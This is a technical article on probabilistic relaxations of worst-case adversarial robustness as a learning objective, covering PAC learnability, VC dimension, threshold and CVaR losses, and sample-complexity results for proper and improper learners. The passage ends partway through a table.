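# Probabilistic relaxations of worst-case adversarial robustness as a learning objective

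## What is worst-case robust learning, and why is it hard?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to its input. In the best-known case, image classification, a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers have studied the problem heavily since about 2013. Under the strictest standard, a classifier is robust at an input only if no allowed change makes it err. A probabilistic relaxation looks instead at the share of allowed changes that cause an error, and treats a small share more leniently. Either standard can serve as a learning objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Researchers use the relaxations because the strict standard is hard to learn and even to compute, and training for it reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

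### The worst-case loss

A binary classifier h gives each input x one of two labels, +1 or −1. Each input has a correct label y, and the pairs (x, y) are drawn from an unknown distribution D. The 0-1 loss on a pair is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise. The risk of h is its average loss over D, which is the probability of an error.

Robustness needs one more ingredient, a perturbation set G. Its members g are the allowed changes, and each of them turns an input x into a perturbed input g(x). For images the usual choice is a small ball around the picture. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give the standard version, in which each pixel value may move by at most a small radius. Many papers write U(x) for the set of perturbed versions of x and never mention the functions g; Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability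 between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that the two descriptions are equivalent. The worst-case loss is

sup over g in G of 1[h(g(x)) ≠ y],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and the supremum (sup) is the largest value over all of G. The loss is therefore 1 as soon as a single allowed change causes an error. The worst-case risk is its average over D. If G contains only the change that leaves x as it is, the worst-case loss is the 0-1 loss again.

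For example, the threshold classifier with cut-off a labels every number below a as +1 and every other number as −1. Suppose the cut-off is 2.3, the input is 2 with correct label +1, and the allowed changes move a number by at most 0.5. The classifier labels 2 correctly, so the 0-1 loss is 0, but it mislabels 2.5, so the worst-case loss is 1.

### Learning from a finite sample

A learner sees only a training sample of n pairs drawn independently from D. Its target is the lowest risk achieved by any classifier in a fixed class, such as all thresholds or all neural networks of a given architecture. The usual criterion of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The class is PAC learnable if, for every accuracy ε and confidence level δ, some finite sample size, the same for every distribution D, suffices to bring the learner's risk within ε of the target with probability at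 least 1 − δ. The realizable setting assumes that some classifier in the class has zero risk, while the agnostic setting drops this assumption.

The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the classifier in the class with the lowest average loss on the training sample. For thresholds in the realizable setting, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* that log(2/δ)/ε examples are enough for the risk to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They mark off a strip of probability ε on each side of the true cut-off. If the sample contains a point from each strip, any cut-off that fits the sample must lie between those points, so its risk is at most ε. A sample of n points misses a given strip with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially in n. With ε and δ both at 5%, 74 examples are enough.

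ERM is a proper learner, because it must output a classifier from the class it is compared with. An improper learner may output any classifier, including one outside that class. For example, each classifier in the class of intervals gives +1 to the points inside one interval and −1 to the rest. A majority vote of the intervals (0, 2), (4, 6) and (0, 6) gives +1 on (0, 2) and (4, 6) but −1 between them, so the vote is not an interval, and a learner that returns it is improper.

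Whether a class is learnable depends on how many patterns of labels it can produce. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, since no threshold gives −1 to the left point and +1 to the right one. The VC dimension of a class (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but a class of sine-wave classifiers with a single parameter has infinite VC dimension.

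Uniform convergence links VC dimension to ERM. For a classifier chosen before seeing the sample, the error rate on a large sample is very likely to be close to the true risk. ERM, however, picks its classifier after seeing the sample, and might pick one that only looks good there. Uniform convergence rules this out with high probability, because it means the sample error is close to the true risk for every classifier in the class at once. If no estimate is off by more than ε/2, the classifier with the lowest sample error has a true risk within ε of the best. For a finite class H, the standard bound shows that log(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to bring every estimate within ε of the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand possible cut-offs, with ε and δ again at 5%, that is 2,120 examples. Infinite classes can also have uniform convergence, because it depends on how many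 different ways the class can label the sample. For example, the infinitely many thresholds produce only n + 1 labellings of n distinct points.

For the 0-1 loss, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. In that case, uniform convergence holds and ERM learns the class from a number of examples that grows in proportion to d. Because ERM always outputs a member of the class, learning under this loss never requires an improper learner.

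### Finite VC dimension is no longer enough

Robust ERM chooses the member of the class with the lowest average worst-case loss on the sample. Adversarial training, the main practical defence, approximates it by searching for a damaging perturbation of each training input and adjusting the network to classify the perturbed version correctly. The theoretical case for this approach rested on uniform convergence, until Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the case fails in general. They constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can PAC learn under the worst-case loss, even in the realizable setting with ordinary balls as perturbation sets. For any proper learner and any sample size, however large, there is a distribution on which some member of the class has worst-case risk zero,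 but with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns a classifier whose worst-case risk exceeds 1/8.

A class this simple can be hard to learn robustly because its worst-case losses can form many more patterns than its labels do. The 0-1 loss depends on the classifier's output at one point, so the 0-1 losses of a class form exactly as many patterns as its labels. The worst-case loss depends on the outputs throughout the ball around x, and is 1 if there is an error anywhere in it. For two inputs whose balls do not overlap, one classifier can err in neither ball, another only in the first, another only in the second, and a fourth in both, which gives all four patterns of loss. But if each classifier errs only at points where the others are all correct, no two fixed points receive all four combinations of labels. Extending this construction to more inputs makes the VC dimension of the worst-case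 losses grow without limit while that of the class stays at 1.

Thresholds avoid this difficulty because the most damaging perturbation is the same for every cut-off. It moves the +1 inputs up by 0.5 and the −1 inputs down by 0.5. Applying this shift to the sample once turns the robust problem into an ordinary one. More generally, fixing one perturbed version of each input in advance does not increase the VC dimension. The extra complexity arises because the adversary picks the perturbation after seeing the classifier.

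Robust ERM also fails only when inputs have a great many perturbations. If each input has at most k perturbed versions, robust ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension d from roughly d log k examples, and Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k. Digital images have finitely many perturbations, but too many for this bound to be much help. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to 8 levels in either direction, log k is about 8,700.

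### Improper learners succeed

Montasser and colleagues also proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set, some improper learner succeeds. Their learner runs robust ERM on many small parts of the sample and combines the resulting classifiers in a majority vote. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d, and for seven years it was unclear whether robust learning requires that many.

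In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reduced the number of examples needed in the realizable setting to a constant multiple of the VC dimension d, with a much simpler vote. The learner draws random resamples of the training data, runs robust ERM on each, and predicts by a vote of the resulting classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate using random halves of the data and extended the result to the agnostic setting. Up to constant factors, an improper learner therefore needs no more examples for the worst-case loss than for the 0-1 loss, whatever the perturbation set.

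A vote works where a single classifier fails because different classifiers are fooled by different perturbations. Suppose robust ERM is run on many independent samples of n examples each. Each resulting classifier may still be fooled somewhere in the ball around a new input, and for the hard classes the chance of this does not shrink as n grows. But on a typical new input, even the perturbation that fools the most classifiers fools only a small fraction of them, of order d/n up to logarithmic factors, so the others outvote them.

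*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) repeats a common complaint about worst-case robust learning, that it can require an arbitrarily large number of examples. This is true for proper learners, but the 2026 bounds refute it for learners that need not be proper.

### Why proper learning still matters

Almost everyone who trains a neural network uses a proper learner. The engineer fixes an architecture and gradient descent adjusts its weights, so the result is a member of the class that the architecture defines. Raman and colleagues give this as a main reason to care about proper learning, and add that proper methods are often simpler to implement.

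Voting also adds computation. Montasser proved that, for some classes, a learner that can access the class only through robust ERM must run it as many times as the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. This can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. At d = 10, that means 2,047 separate rounds of robust training, however much data there is. This is the worst case, and for linear classifiers the dual dimension is at most d. But even a vote among a few classifiers multiplies the computation needed for adversarial training, which is already heavy for one network.

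It is less certain how far the negative theorem explains the behaviour of real networks, because it concerns a class constructed to prove the theorem. Adversarially trained networks do often show a wide gap between robust accuracy on the training data and on new data, and longer training can widen it, as one would expect if uniform convergence were failing. But the gap could have other causes. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that for certain mixtures of two Gaussians, ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. This is consistent with the 2026 bounds, which cover the hardest distribution for each class and so already allow for more data than an easy distribution needs.

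### Lost accuracy and an intractable supremum

Two further complaints are unrelated to sample size. The first is that classifiers trained against the worst case do worse on clean (unaltered) inputs. This can happen even with a simple threshold classifier. Suppose the sample contains the input 1.0 with label +1 and the input 1.4 with label −1, and perturbations can again shift an input by up to 0.5. A cut-off at 1.2 labels both inputs correctly, but some perturbation moves each across the cut-off, so the worst-case loss is 1 on both. A cut-off at 1.6 labels the first input correctly under every perturbation but mislabels the second even when it is unaltered. Its worst-case loss is 1 on only the second input, so robust ERM chooses it over the cut-off at 1.2.

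Robustness still comes with a sizeable loss of accuracy on real images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. When an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the robust models label 82–94% of clean images correctly and 27–64% of attacked ones. The loss persists when each robust model is compared with an ordinary one of the same architecture, but it depends on the perturbation set. When the limit applies to the Euclidean size of the whole change, with radius 0.5, some robust models equal or beat the ordinary reference model, which scores 99.44%.

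The other complaint is that the supremum is hard to compute. Evaluating the worst-case loss at a single input requires finding the most damaging perturbation in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Robey and colleagues point out that this optimisation problem is not concave for neural networks. A gradient search can therefore stall at a perturbation that is far from the worst. If the search finds an error, the loss is certainly 1, but if it finds none, the loss may be 0 or the search may have missed an error.

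Exact methods avoid this doubt but are computationally hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Even for networks four units wide, applied repeatedly to their own output, checking that a property holds for every input in a region is coNP-complete, which places it among problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Approximating the worst output to within a fixed small error is NP-hard. The difficulty can persist even when the weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added random noise to every weight and proved that, under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network. Particular trained networks may be easier to check than these worst cases, but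 adversarial training cannot rely on that, and it must repeat the search for every training example at every pass through the data.

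## What replaces the worst case, and how does the failure fraction become a margin?

Raman and colleagues replace the worst-case adversary, who searches for the most damaging change, with a lazy one, who does not search at all. The lazy adversary fixes a probability distribution μ over the perturbation set G in advance, draws a single perturbation g from μ, and passes g(x) to the classifier. The adversary's chance of success at a labelled input (x, y) is the failure fraction

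P = Pr[h(g(x)) ≠ y], with g drawn from μ.

The threshold classifier with cut-off 2.3 is again given the input 2, with correct label +1 and shifts of at most 0.5. Its worst-case loss is 1. If all shifts are equally likely, the perturbed input is spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, and the classifier errs from 2.3 upwards, so P = 0.2. If small shifts are likelier than large ones, with a density that falls linearly from its peak at zero shift to zero at a shift of 0.5 in either direction, P drops to 0.08. The worst-case loss is still 1 because it depends only on which shifts are allowed, not on how likely each one is.

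The failure fraction is much easier to estimate than the supremum, since it requires no optimisation. One draws perturbations at random, classifies the results and counts the errors. If the true P is 0.03, a thousand draws estimate it with a standard error of about 0.005. Very small fractions are harder to estimate. If one perturbation in a million causes an error, a thousand draws will almost certainly produce no errors.

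Researchers first used P to evaluate networks trained in other ways. According to *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the earliest examples was the 2019 work of Webb and colleagues, whose estimator is especially useful when failures are very rare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found only four studies that explicitly aimed to train networks for a low failure fraction. Much of this literature reports 1 − P, the share of perturbations the classifier gets right, under the name "probabilistic robustness".

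### From failure fraction to margin

Because both labels are +1 or −1, the product y·h(g(x)) is +1 when the classifier is right about g(x) and −1 when it is wrong. With g drawn from μ, the first happens with probability 1 − P and the second with probability P. The average of the product is therefore

(1 − P)·(+1) + P·(−1) = 1 − 2P.

The correct label y is the same for every g, so it can move outside the average. This gives the robust margin

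m = y · E[h(g(x))] = 1 − 2P, or equivalently P = (1 − m)/2,

where E is the average over g drawn from μ. The margin is 1 if the classifier is right for every perturbation that μ can produce, 0 if it is right for half of them, and −1 if it is always wrong. In the threshold example with equally likely shifts, the average output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and since y is +1 the margin is also 0.6.

Substituting (1 − m)/2 for P turns any loss on P into a loss on m. The substitution reverses the direction and halves every slope, so a loss that rises by 20 per unit of P falls by 10 per unit of m. Because the relation between P and m is affine (its graph is a straight line), the substitution otherwise preserves the loss's shape, including convexity and any jumps. The steepness in m will matter for learning because the number of examples that empirical risk minimisation needs depends on it.

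With more than two classes, the product y·h(g(x)) no longer makes sense, but one can still use the failure fraction P to define the margin as 1 − 2P.

### Losses on the margin

The simplest choice is the average loss, which is P itself. Averaged over the data distribution D, it equals the ordinary error rate on randomly perturbed data, so minimising it means training with random perturbations. Robey and colleagues trace this form of data augmentation back to 1992 and object that it leaves classifiers too fragile. A classifier that fails on 3% of the perturbations of every input has an average loss of only 0.03, but an adversary who can search the perturbations will fool it every time.

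Raman and colleagues also consider three standard losses from ordinary classification, applied to the robust margin:

- The hinge loss is usually the larger of 1 − m and 0, so that it clips to zero once the margin passes 1. The robust margin is never more than 1, so the clipping never happens and the loss is 1 − m = 2P. This is twice the average loss, and minimising it selects the same classifiers.
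- The squared loss is (y − E[h(g(x))])². Multiplying the bracket by y can only change its sign, so the loss equals (1 − m)² = 4P².
- The exponential loss is e^(−m) = e^(2P − 1). It runs from 0.37 when P = 0 to 2.72 when P = 1, so even a perfect classifier has a positive loss.

None of the three approximates the worst case well. The squared loss is below the average loss whenever P is under a quarter, so it is more lenient in the range where a robust classifier should operate. It also has the wrong curvature. Suppose one classifier fails on 3% of the perturbations of each of two inputs, while another fails on 6% for the first input and none for the second. The squared losses add up to 0.0072 for the first classifier and 0.0144 for the second, so the squared loss is lower when failures are spread over many inputs. The worst-case losses add up to 2 and 1, so the worst-case loss is lower when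 failures are concentrated. To resemble the worst case, a loss has to rise steeply as soon as P exceeds zero and then flatten out.

The capped linear loss is the smaller of P/ρ and 1, where P is the failure fraction and the tolerance ρ is between 0 and 1. In terms of the margin m = 1 − 2P, it is the smaller of (1 − m)/(2ρ) and 1. At ρ = 1 it is the average loss, and a smaller ρ makes the first few failures add more to the loss.

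The threshold loss is instead 1 if P exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise. Equivalently, it is 1 if the margin m is below 1 − 2ρ. Robey and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for perturbations that add a vector to the input, and Raman and colleagues extended it to arbitrary perturbation sets. It is appealing because ρ is easy to interpret. The risk is the probability of drawing an input on which the classifier fails for more than a fraction ρ of perturbations. Robey and colleagues motivate the loss by a practice in operations research and control theory, where engineers often require a constraint to hold only with high probability because most of the burden of requiring it always comes from a few rare events.

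Even with ρ set to 0, the threshold loss can differ from the worst-case loss. It is 1 only if P is positive, so it is 0 when errors exist but have total probability zero under μ. For instance, if the cut-off in the threshold example is exactly 2.5, the classifier errs on a single perturbed input, 2.5 itself, which a uniform μ draws with probability zero. The worst-case loss is then 1, but P is 0, and so is the threshold loss for every ρ.

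### Two earlier relaxations

Two other families of losses between the average and the worst case are older than the threshold loss. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the L^q norm of the loss over perturbations. For a loss ℓ that takes the value ℓ(g) at perturbation g, it is

(E[ℓ(g)^q])^(1/q), with q at least 1.

Raising losses to a high power makes the largest ones dominate the average, and the outer root returns the result to the original scale. At q = 1 the norm is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the largest loss. Rice and colleagues state this limit for smooth losses and exclude the 0-1 loss, where errors of probability zero again make a difference. Since 0 and 1 do not change when raised to a power, the average inside the bracket for the 0-1 loss is P, and the norm is P^(1/q).

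The tilted loss comes from *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) and its longer successor by Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*. It is

(1/t)·ln E[e^(t·ℓ)],

where a larger t gives more weight to high losses. The limits are the average loss as t approaches 0 and the maximum as t goes to infinity, and a negative t favours low losses instead. Li and colleagues average over training examples, for purposes such as limiting the influence of outliers or treating subgroups fairly. Robey and colleagues wrote the same formula with the average over perturbations. For the 0-1 loss, e^(t·ℓ) equals e^t with probability P and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + P(e^t − 1), so the tilted loss is (1/t)·ln(1 + P(e^t − 1)).

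For example, suppose an input has 1,000 equally likely perturbations and a classifier fails on 30 of them. Then the failure fraction is P = 0.03 and the margin is m = 0.94.

| Loss | In terms of P | In terms of m | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 1 if P > 0 | 1 if m < 1 | 1 |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.01 | 1 if P > 0.01 | 1 if m < 0.98 | 1 |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.05 | 1 if P > 0.05 | 1 if m < 0.9 | 0 |
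| Tilted, t = 10 | 0.1·ln(1 + P(e¹⁰ − 1)) | 0.1·ln(1 + (1 − m)(e¹⁰ − 1)/2) | 0.65 |
| Capped linear, ρ = 0.05 | min(20P, 1) | min(10(1 − m), 1) | 0.6 |
| Exponential | e^(2P − 1) | e^(−m) | 0.39 |
| L² norm | √P | √((1 − m)/2) | 0.17 |
| Hinge | 2P | 1 − m | 0.06 |
| Average | P | (1 − m)/2 | 0.03 |
| Squared | 4P² | (1 − m)² | 0.0036 |

The worst-case loss appears here as a function of P only because each of the 1,000 perturbations has positive probability.

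Robey and colleagues complain that q and t have no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes them hard to choose, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the point. This is somewhat overstated for the 0-1 loss, since one can compute the failure fraction at which each loss reaches one half. That fraction is 2^(−q) for the L^q norm (25% at q = 2) and 1/(1 + e^(t/2)) for the tilted loss (0.67% at t = 10). For the capped linear loss it is ρ/2 (2.5% at ρ = 0.05). But unlike the threshold loss, neither older loss has a tolerance: every positive failure fraction P gives a positive loss, and only P = 1 gives the full loss. The complaint does hold for losses that also depend on the classifier's confidence, because P alone no longer determines their value.

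A high q also makes the norm hard to estimate. Rice and colleagues estimated it for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, with perturbations distributed uniformly over changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel value. The average loss was 0.45, and the loss under a strong attack was 18.1. At q = 1,000, an estimate from 500 random perturbations was only 1.2, because random draws rarely hit the few perturbations with very high loss that dominate the norm. An estimator that used gradients to move gradually towards such perturbations gave 5.0 with the same number of steps. This is still far below the loss under attack, perhaps because the worst perturbations are so rare that the true norm is also low, or because the estimator still misses many of them.

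### The ρ-essential supremum

Networks are rarely trained on the 0-1 loss, because it is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. To extend the threshold loss to such cases, Robey and colleagues define the ρ-essential supremum. It is the smallest level that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations:

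ρ-ess sup ℓ = inf{u : Pr[ℓ(g) > u] ≤ ρ}.

Suppose the cross-entropy loss in the example is 0.1 on the 970 perturbations the network classifies correctly, 2 on 20 of the failures and 5 on the other 10. The ρ-essential supremum is 0.1 at ρ = 0.05, because 3% of the perturbations have a higher loss. It is 2 at ρ = 0.01, because exactly 1% have a higher loss, and 5 at ρ = 0.

With the 0-1 loss, this definition reduces to the threshold loss. If P is at most ρ, at most a fraction ρ of perturbations have a loss above 0, so the level is 0. If P is larger than ρ, more than a fraction ρ of perturbations have a loss of 1, so the level is 1.

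At ρ = 1/2 the ρ-essential supremum is a median of the loss, which need not equal the average loss. Robey and colleagues say that ρ = 1/2 recovers the average whenever μ is symmetric, as uniform and Gaussian distributions are, but a symmetric distribution of perturbations does not make the distribution of losses symmetric. With the 0-1 loss and P = 0.03, for example, the median is 0 and the average is 0.03, whatever the shape of μ.

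Another weakness of the ρ-essential supremum is that it does not depend on how large the ignored losses are. If the ten losses of 5 in the example rose to 500, its value at ρ = 0.05 would still be 0.1. It is also hard to optimise. In finance, the same quantity is called "value at risk" and has the same difficulties.

### Conditional value at risk

The remedy comes from finance, where *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, by Rockafellar and Uryasev, proposed choosing a portfolio by minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of value at risk. CVaR at tail ρ is the average loss over the worst ρ fraction of perturbations. In the cross-entropy example with ρ = 0.05, the worst 50 perturbations give ten losses of 5, twenty of 2 and twenty of 0.1, so CVaR is 1.84. CVaR is never below the ρ-essential supremum, because it averages losses that are all at least that high. Robey and colleagues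 write CVaR at tail ρ with the subscript 1 − ρ, while other papers use the tail itself as the subscript.

Robey and colleagues describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the relevant quantile. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when many losses are tied, as they are with the 0-1 loss. With P = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, the quantile is 0, so the formula averages over every perturbation and returns 0.03. The correct calculation includes only enough of the tied perturbations to fill the tail. Among 1,000 perturbations, the worst 50 are the 30 failures and any 20 of the successes, so CVaR is 30/50 = 0.6. Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers distributions with ties like these.

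For optimisation, the useful definition is

CVaR = inf over α of { α + E[(ℓ(g) − α)₊]/ρ },

where (z)₊ is the larger of z and 0. Raising α slightly increases the first term at a rate of 1 and reduces the second at a rate of Pr[ℓ > α]/ρ. The trade is worthwhile as long as more than a fraction ρ of perturbations have a loss above α, so the best α is the ρ-essential supremum. In the cross-entropy example that is 0.1. The excess losses are 1.9 for twenty perturbations and 4.9 for ten, a total of 87. Dividing by 1,000 and then by 0.05 gives 1.74, and adding α gives 1.84, as before.

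The value 0.6 for the 0-1 loss is also the capped linear loss in the table, and the two always agree. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, prove this by minimising over α directly. The 0-1 loss is 1 with probability P and 0 with probability 1 − P, so the expression to minimise is

α + (P/ρ)·(1 − α)₊ + ((1 − P)/ρ)·(−α)₊.

Above α = 1, both bracketed terms vanish and the expression equals α, so lowering α to 1 reduces it. Below α = 0, the slope is 1 − 1/ρ, which is negative when ρ is less than 1, so raising α to 0 reduces it. Between 0 and 1, the expression is α + (P/ρ)(1 − α), which is linear in α, so it reaches its minimum at an endpoint, where it equals P/ρ at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1. The minimum is therefore the smaller of P/ρ and 1, which is the capped linear loss.

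CVaR is also the average of the r-essential suprema over all tolerances r from 0 to ρ, which gives the same result. For the 0-1 loss, this makes the capped linear loss an average of threshold losses. In the example, the threshold loss is 1 for tolerances below 0.03 and 0 for those from 0.03 to 0.05, so its average is three fifths.

Papers describe this relaxation as both convex and concave, and both descriptions are correct because they refer to different variables. Robey and colleagues call CVaR the tightest convex upper bound on the ρ-essential supremum. It is convex in the losses, so if two classifiers' losses are averaged perturbation by perturbation, the CVaR of the result is at most the average of their CVaRs. For example, suppose two classifiers each fail on 50 of the 1,000 perturbations, with no failures in common. At ρ = 0.05 each has a CVaR of 1. Their averaged loss is 1/2 on 100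 perturbations and 0 elsewhere, so its CVaR is only 1/2. Bungert and colleagues call the capped linear loss the smallest concave function of P that lies above the threshold loss. It is concave in P because its graph rises linearly to 1 and then stays flat. Convexity in the losses helps with training, where CVaR replaces the ρ-essential supremum.

Zhang and colleagues give a general form in which a "risk function" turns the distribution of losses over perturbations into one number. They list the plain average, CVaR and the entropic value at risk as the versions in use. The entropic value at risk is the minimum over positive t of the tilted loss plus ln(1/ρ)/t, so fixing ρ determines t. It is more cautious than CVaR. For P = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, it is about 0.93, while CVaR is 0.6.

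### Score margins and majority votes

In classification, "margin" usually refers to a different quantity, the score margin. A neural network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its score margin at an input is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses this quantity with the sign reversed and counts an attack as successful when a wrong class ties with or beats the correct one. The failure fraction is then the probability, over random perturbations, that the score margin is zero or negative.

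The two margins can differ widely. The score margin describes one input at a time and can be any real number, while m summarises the labels over all perturbations and lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the score margin by ten but changes no labels, so m stays the same. A network whose score margin is 0.01 on every perturbed input has m = 1. A network with a score margin of 7 on the unaltered input can still have a low m if its scores change quickly near that input.

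The robust margin also resembles the margin of a vote in which each perturbation counts once. Randomised smoothing, a well-known defence, uses such a vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a defender who adds random noise to many copies of an input that an attacker may already have altered, then outputs the majority label. Here the noise comes from the adversary, and the classifier outputs h(g(x)) for the one perturbation drawn. In the example with P = 0.03, a vote over the perturbations of x would be correct by 970 to 30, but h itself errs on three draws in a hundred. Apart from ties, the vote is wrong only when P exceeds 1/2, so its 0-1 loss at x is the threshold loss of h at ρ = 1/2. The voting classifier need not belong to the same class as h, so a learner that outputs it may be improper.

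Ahmadi and colleagues propose a loss in which each input has a family of perturbation distributions, and the adversary draws from the one with the highest failure fraction. If the family contains a single distribution, this is the average loss. It becomes the worst-case loss if the family contains, for each perturbation, a distribution that always draws it. Suppose the 1,000 perturbations in the example fall into ten groups of 100, with a uniform distribution on each group. If the 30 failures are spread evenly over the groups, the loss is 0.03, but if they all fall in one group, it is 0.3. Apart from this loss and the worst-case loss, every loss in the table requires the adversary to commit to one distribution in advance.

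## Does tolerating a few failures make learning easier?

Tolerating a few failures makes learning easier for some classes of classifiers. But at every tolerance ρ below 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. Both results concern the threshold loss, which is 1 at an input if the failure fraction P exceeds ρ and 0 otherwise.

### A class that a small tolerance makes easy

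Robey and colleagues define sample complexity as the number of examples needed for the lowest average loss on the sample to come within ε of the lowest true risk. They prove that for every constant ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class whose sample complexity is of order log(1/ρ₀)/ε² at ρ = 0, but only of order 1/ε² when ρ lies between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. The same class also needs about 1/ε² examples under the 0-1 loss, so with a small tolerance, learning it robustly takes the same order of examples as learning it without robustness.

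For ρ₀ = 0.01, the construction uses eight inputs, called centres, whose perturbation balls do not overlap. The class has 256 classifiers, one for each string of eight bits. Each centre has 128 thin regions called slivers around it, one for each string with a 1 in that centre's position. Each sliver has probability at most 0.01/8 under the perturbation distribution μ. A classifier outputs −1 on the slivers that belong to its own string and +1 everywhere else.

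Suppose the correct label of every centre is +1. At ρ = 0, a single sliver makes the loss 1, so a classifier's losses on the eight centres are the bits of its string. All 256 loss patterns occur, so the losses have VC dimension 8. At ρ = 0.01, the slivers can never raise P above the tolerance, because each classifier has at most eight of them, with a combined probability of at most 0.01.

At ρ = 0.01, the class becomes easy to learn because, on any given input, all its classifiers have the same loss, which is 0 if the correct label is +1 and 1 if it is −1. The learner can pick any of them and needs the 1/ε² examples only to estimate their shared risk. The example would be stronger evidence that tolerance makes learning easier if some classifiers were better than others and a small sample sufficed to find them.

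The gain also grows slowly. Reducing ρ₀ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of centres in the construction from 8 to 21. Robey and colleagues describe the sample complexity as exponentially smaller than that of adversarial training, but the factor in their result is of order log(1/ρ₀). In their list of contributions, they also state without restriction to particular classes that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, which is not true in general.

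*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* restates the result without the upper limit of 1 − ρ₀, but some upper limit is necessary. Suppose the correct label of the eight centres is −1, ρ = 0.999 and each sliver has probability 0.00125. If a classifier has a sliver at a given centre, it is right on that sliver and wrong elsewhere in the ball, so P = 0.99875 and its loss there is 0. If it has no sliver there, P = 1 and its loss is 1. All 256 patterns of loss on the eight centres therefore occur again. Nobody would use such a large tolerance in practice, but the example shows that a larger ρ does not always make a class easier to learn.

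### Every tolerance has a class that defeats proper learners

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) proved in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, the first version of their 2023 paper, that finite VC dimension is not enough for proper learning under the threshold loss. For every ρ in [0, 1), there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can PAC learn at tolerance ρ. This extends Montasser and colleagues' earlier result for the worst-case loss.

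This happens even when μ is uniform and the perturbation sets are ordinary ℓp balls, a family that includes Euclidean balls and the boxes that limit the change to each pixel. The theorem holds even in the realizable setting and at ρ = 0.99, where a classifier can get 99% of the perturbations of an input wrong and still count as robust there.

The two results are compatible because they concern different classes. Robey and colleagues show that, for any small ρ₀, some class is easy to learn at tolerances from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. Raman and colleagues show that, for any ρ, some class is impossible for proper learners to learn at that ρ. Neither theorem determines how hard it is to learn a class that someone wants to use in practice.

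The threshold loss causes no difficulty, for instance, for classifiers on a line that predict +1 below a cut-off and −1 above it. Suppose that all shifts of at most 0.5 are equally likely and that ρ = 0.1. At an input x with correct label +1, the failure fraction exceeds 0.1 exactly when the cut-off is below x + 0.4. At an input with correct label −1, it exceeds 0.1 when the cut-off is above x − 0.4. Moving the +1 inputs up by 0.4 and the −1 inputs down by 0.4 therefore gives an ordinary learning problem, just as moving them by 0.5 does for the worst-case loss.

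### Two centres and four classifiers

The negative theorem rests on a lemma that, for any tolerance ρ, the threshold losses of a class can have arbitrarily large VC dimension while the class itself has VC dimension at most 1. The slivers used by Robey and colleagues are too small to exceed a positive ρ, so they do not suffice to prove the lemma in that case. Raman and colleagues add a region around each centre on which every classifier errs. Errors there already equal the tolerance, so any further sliver changes the loss from 0 to 1.

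The smallest interesting case has two centres, which can be placed at 0 and 10 on a line. Both have correct label +1, ρ is 0.1, and all shifts of less than 0.5 are equally likely. The perturbed inputs are therefore uniform over an interval of length 1 around each centre, so the probability of a region inside the interval is its length. All four classifiers output −1 on the shared regions from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 10.1 to 10.2. Each also outputs −1 on its own slivers, if it has any, and +1 everywhere else.

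| Classifier | Sliver near 0 | Sliver near 10 | P at 0 and 10 | Margin at 0 and 10 | Loss at 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
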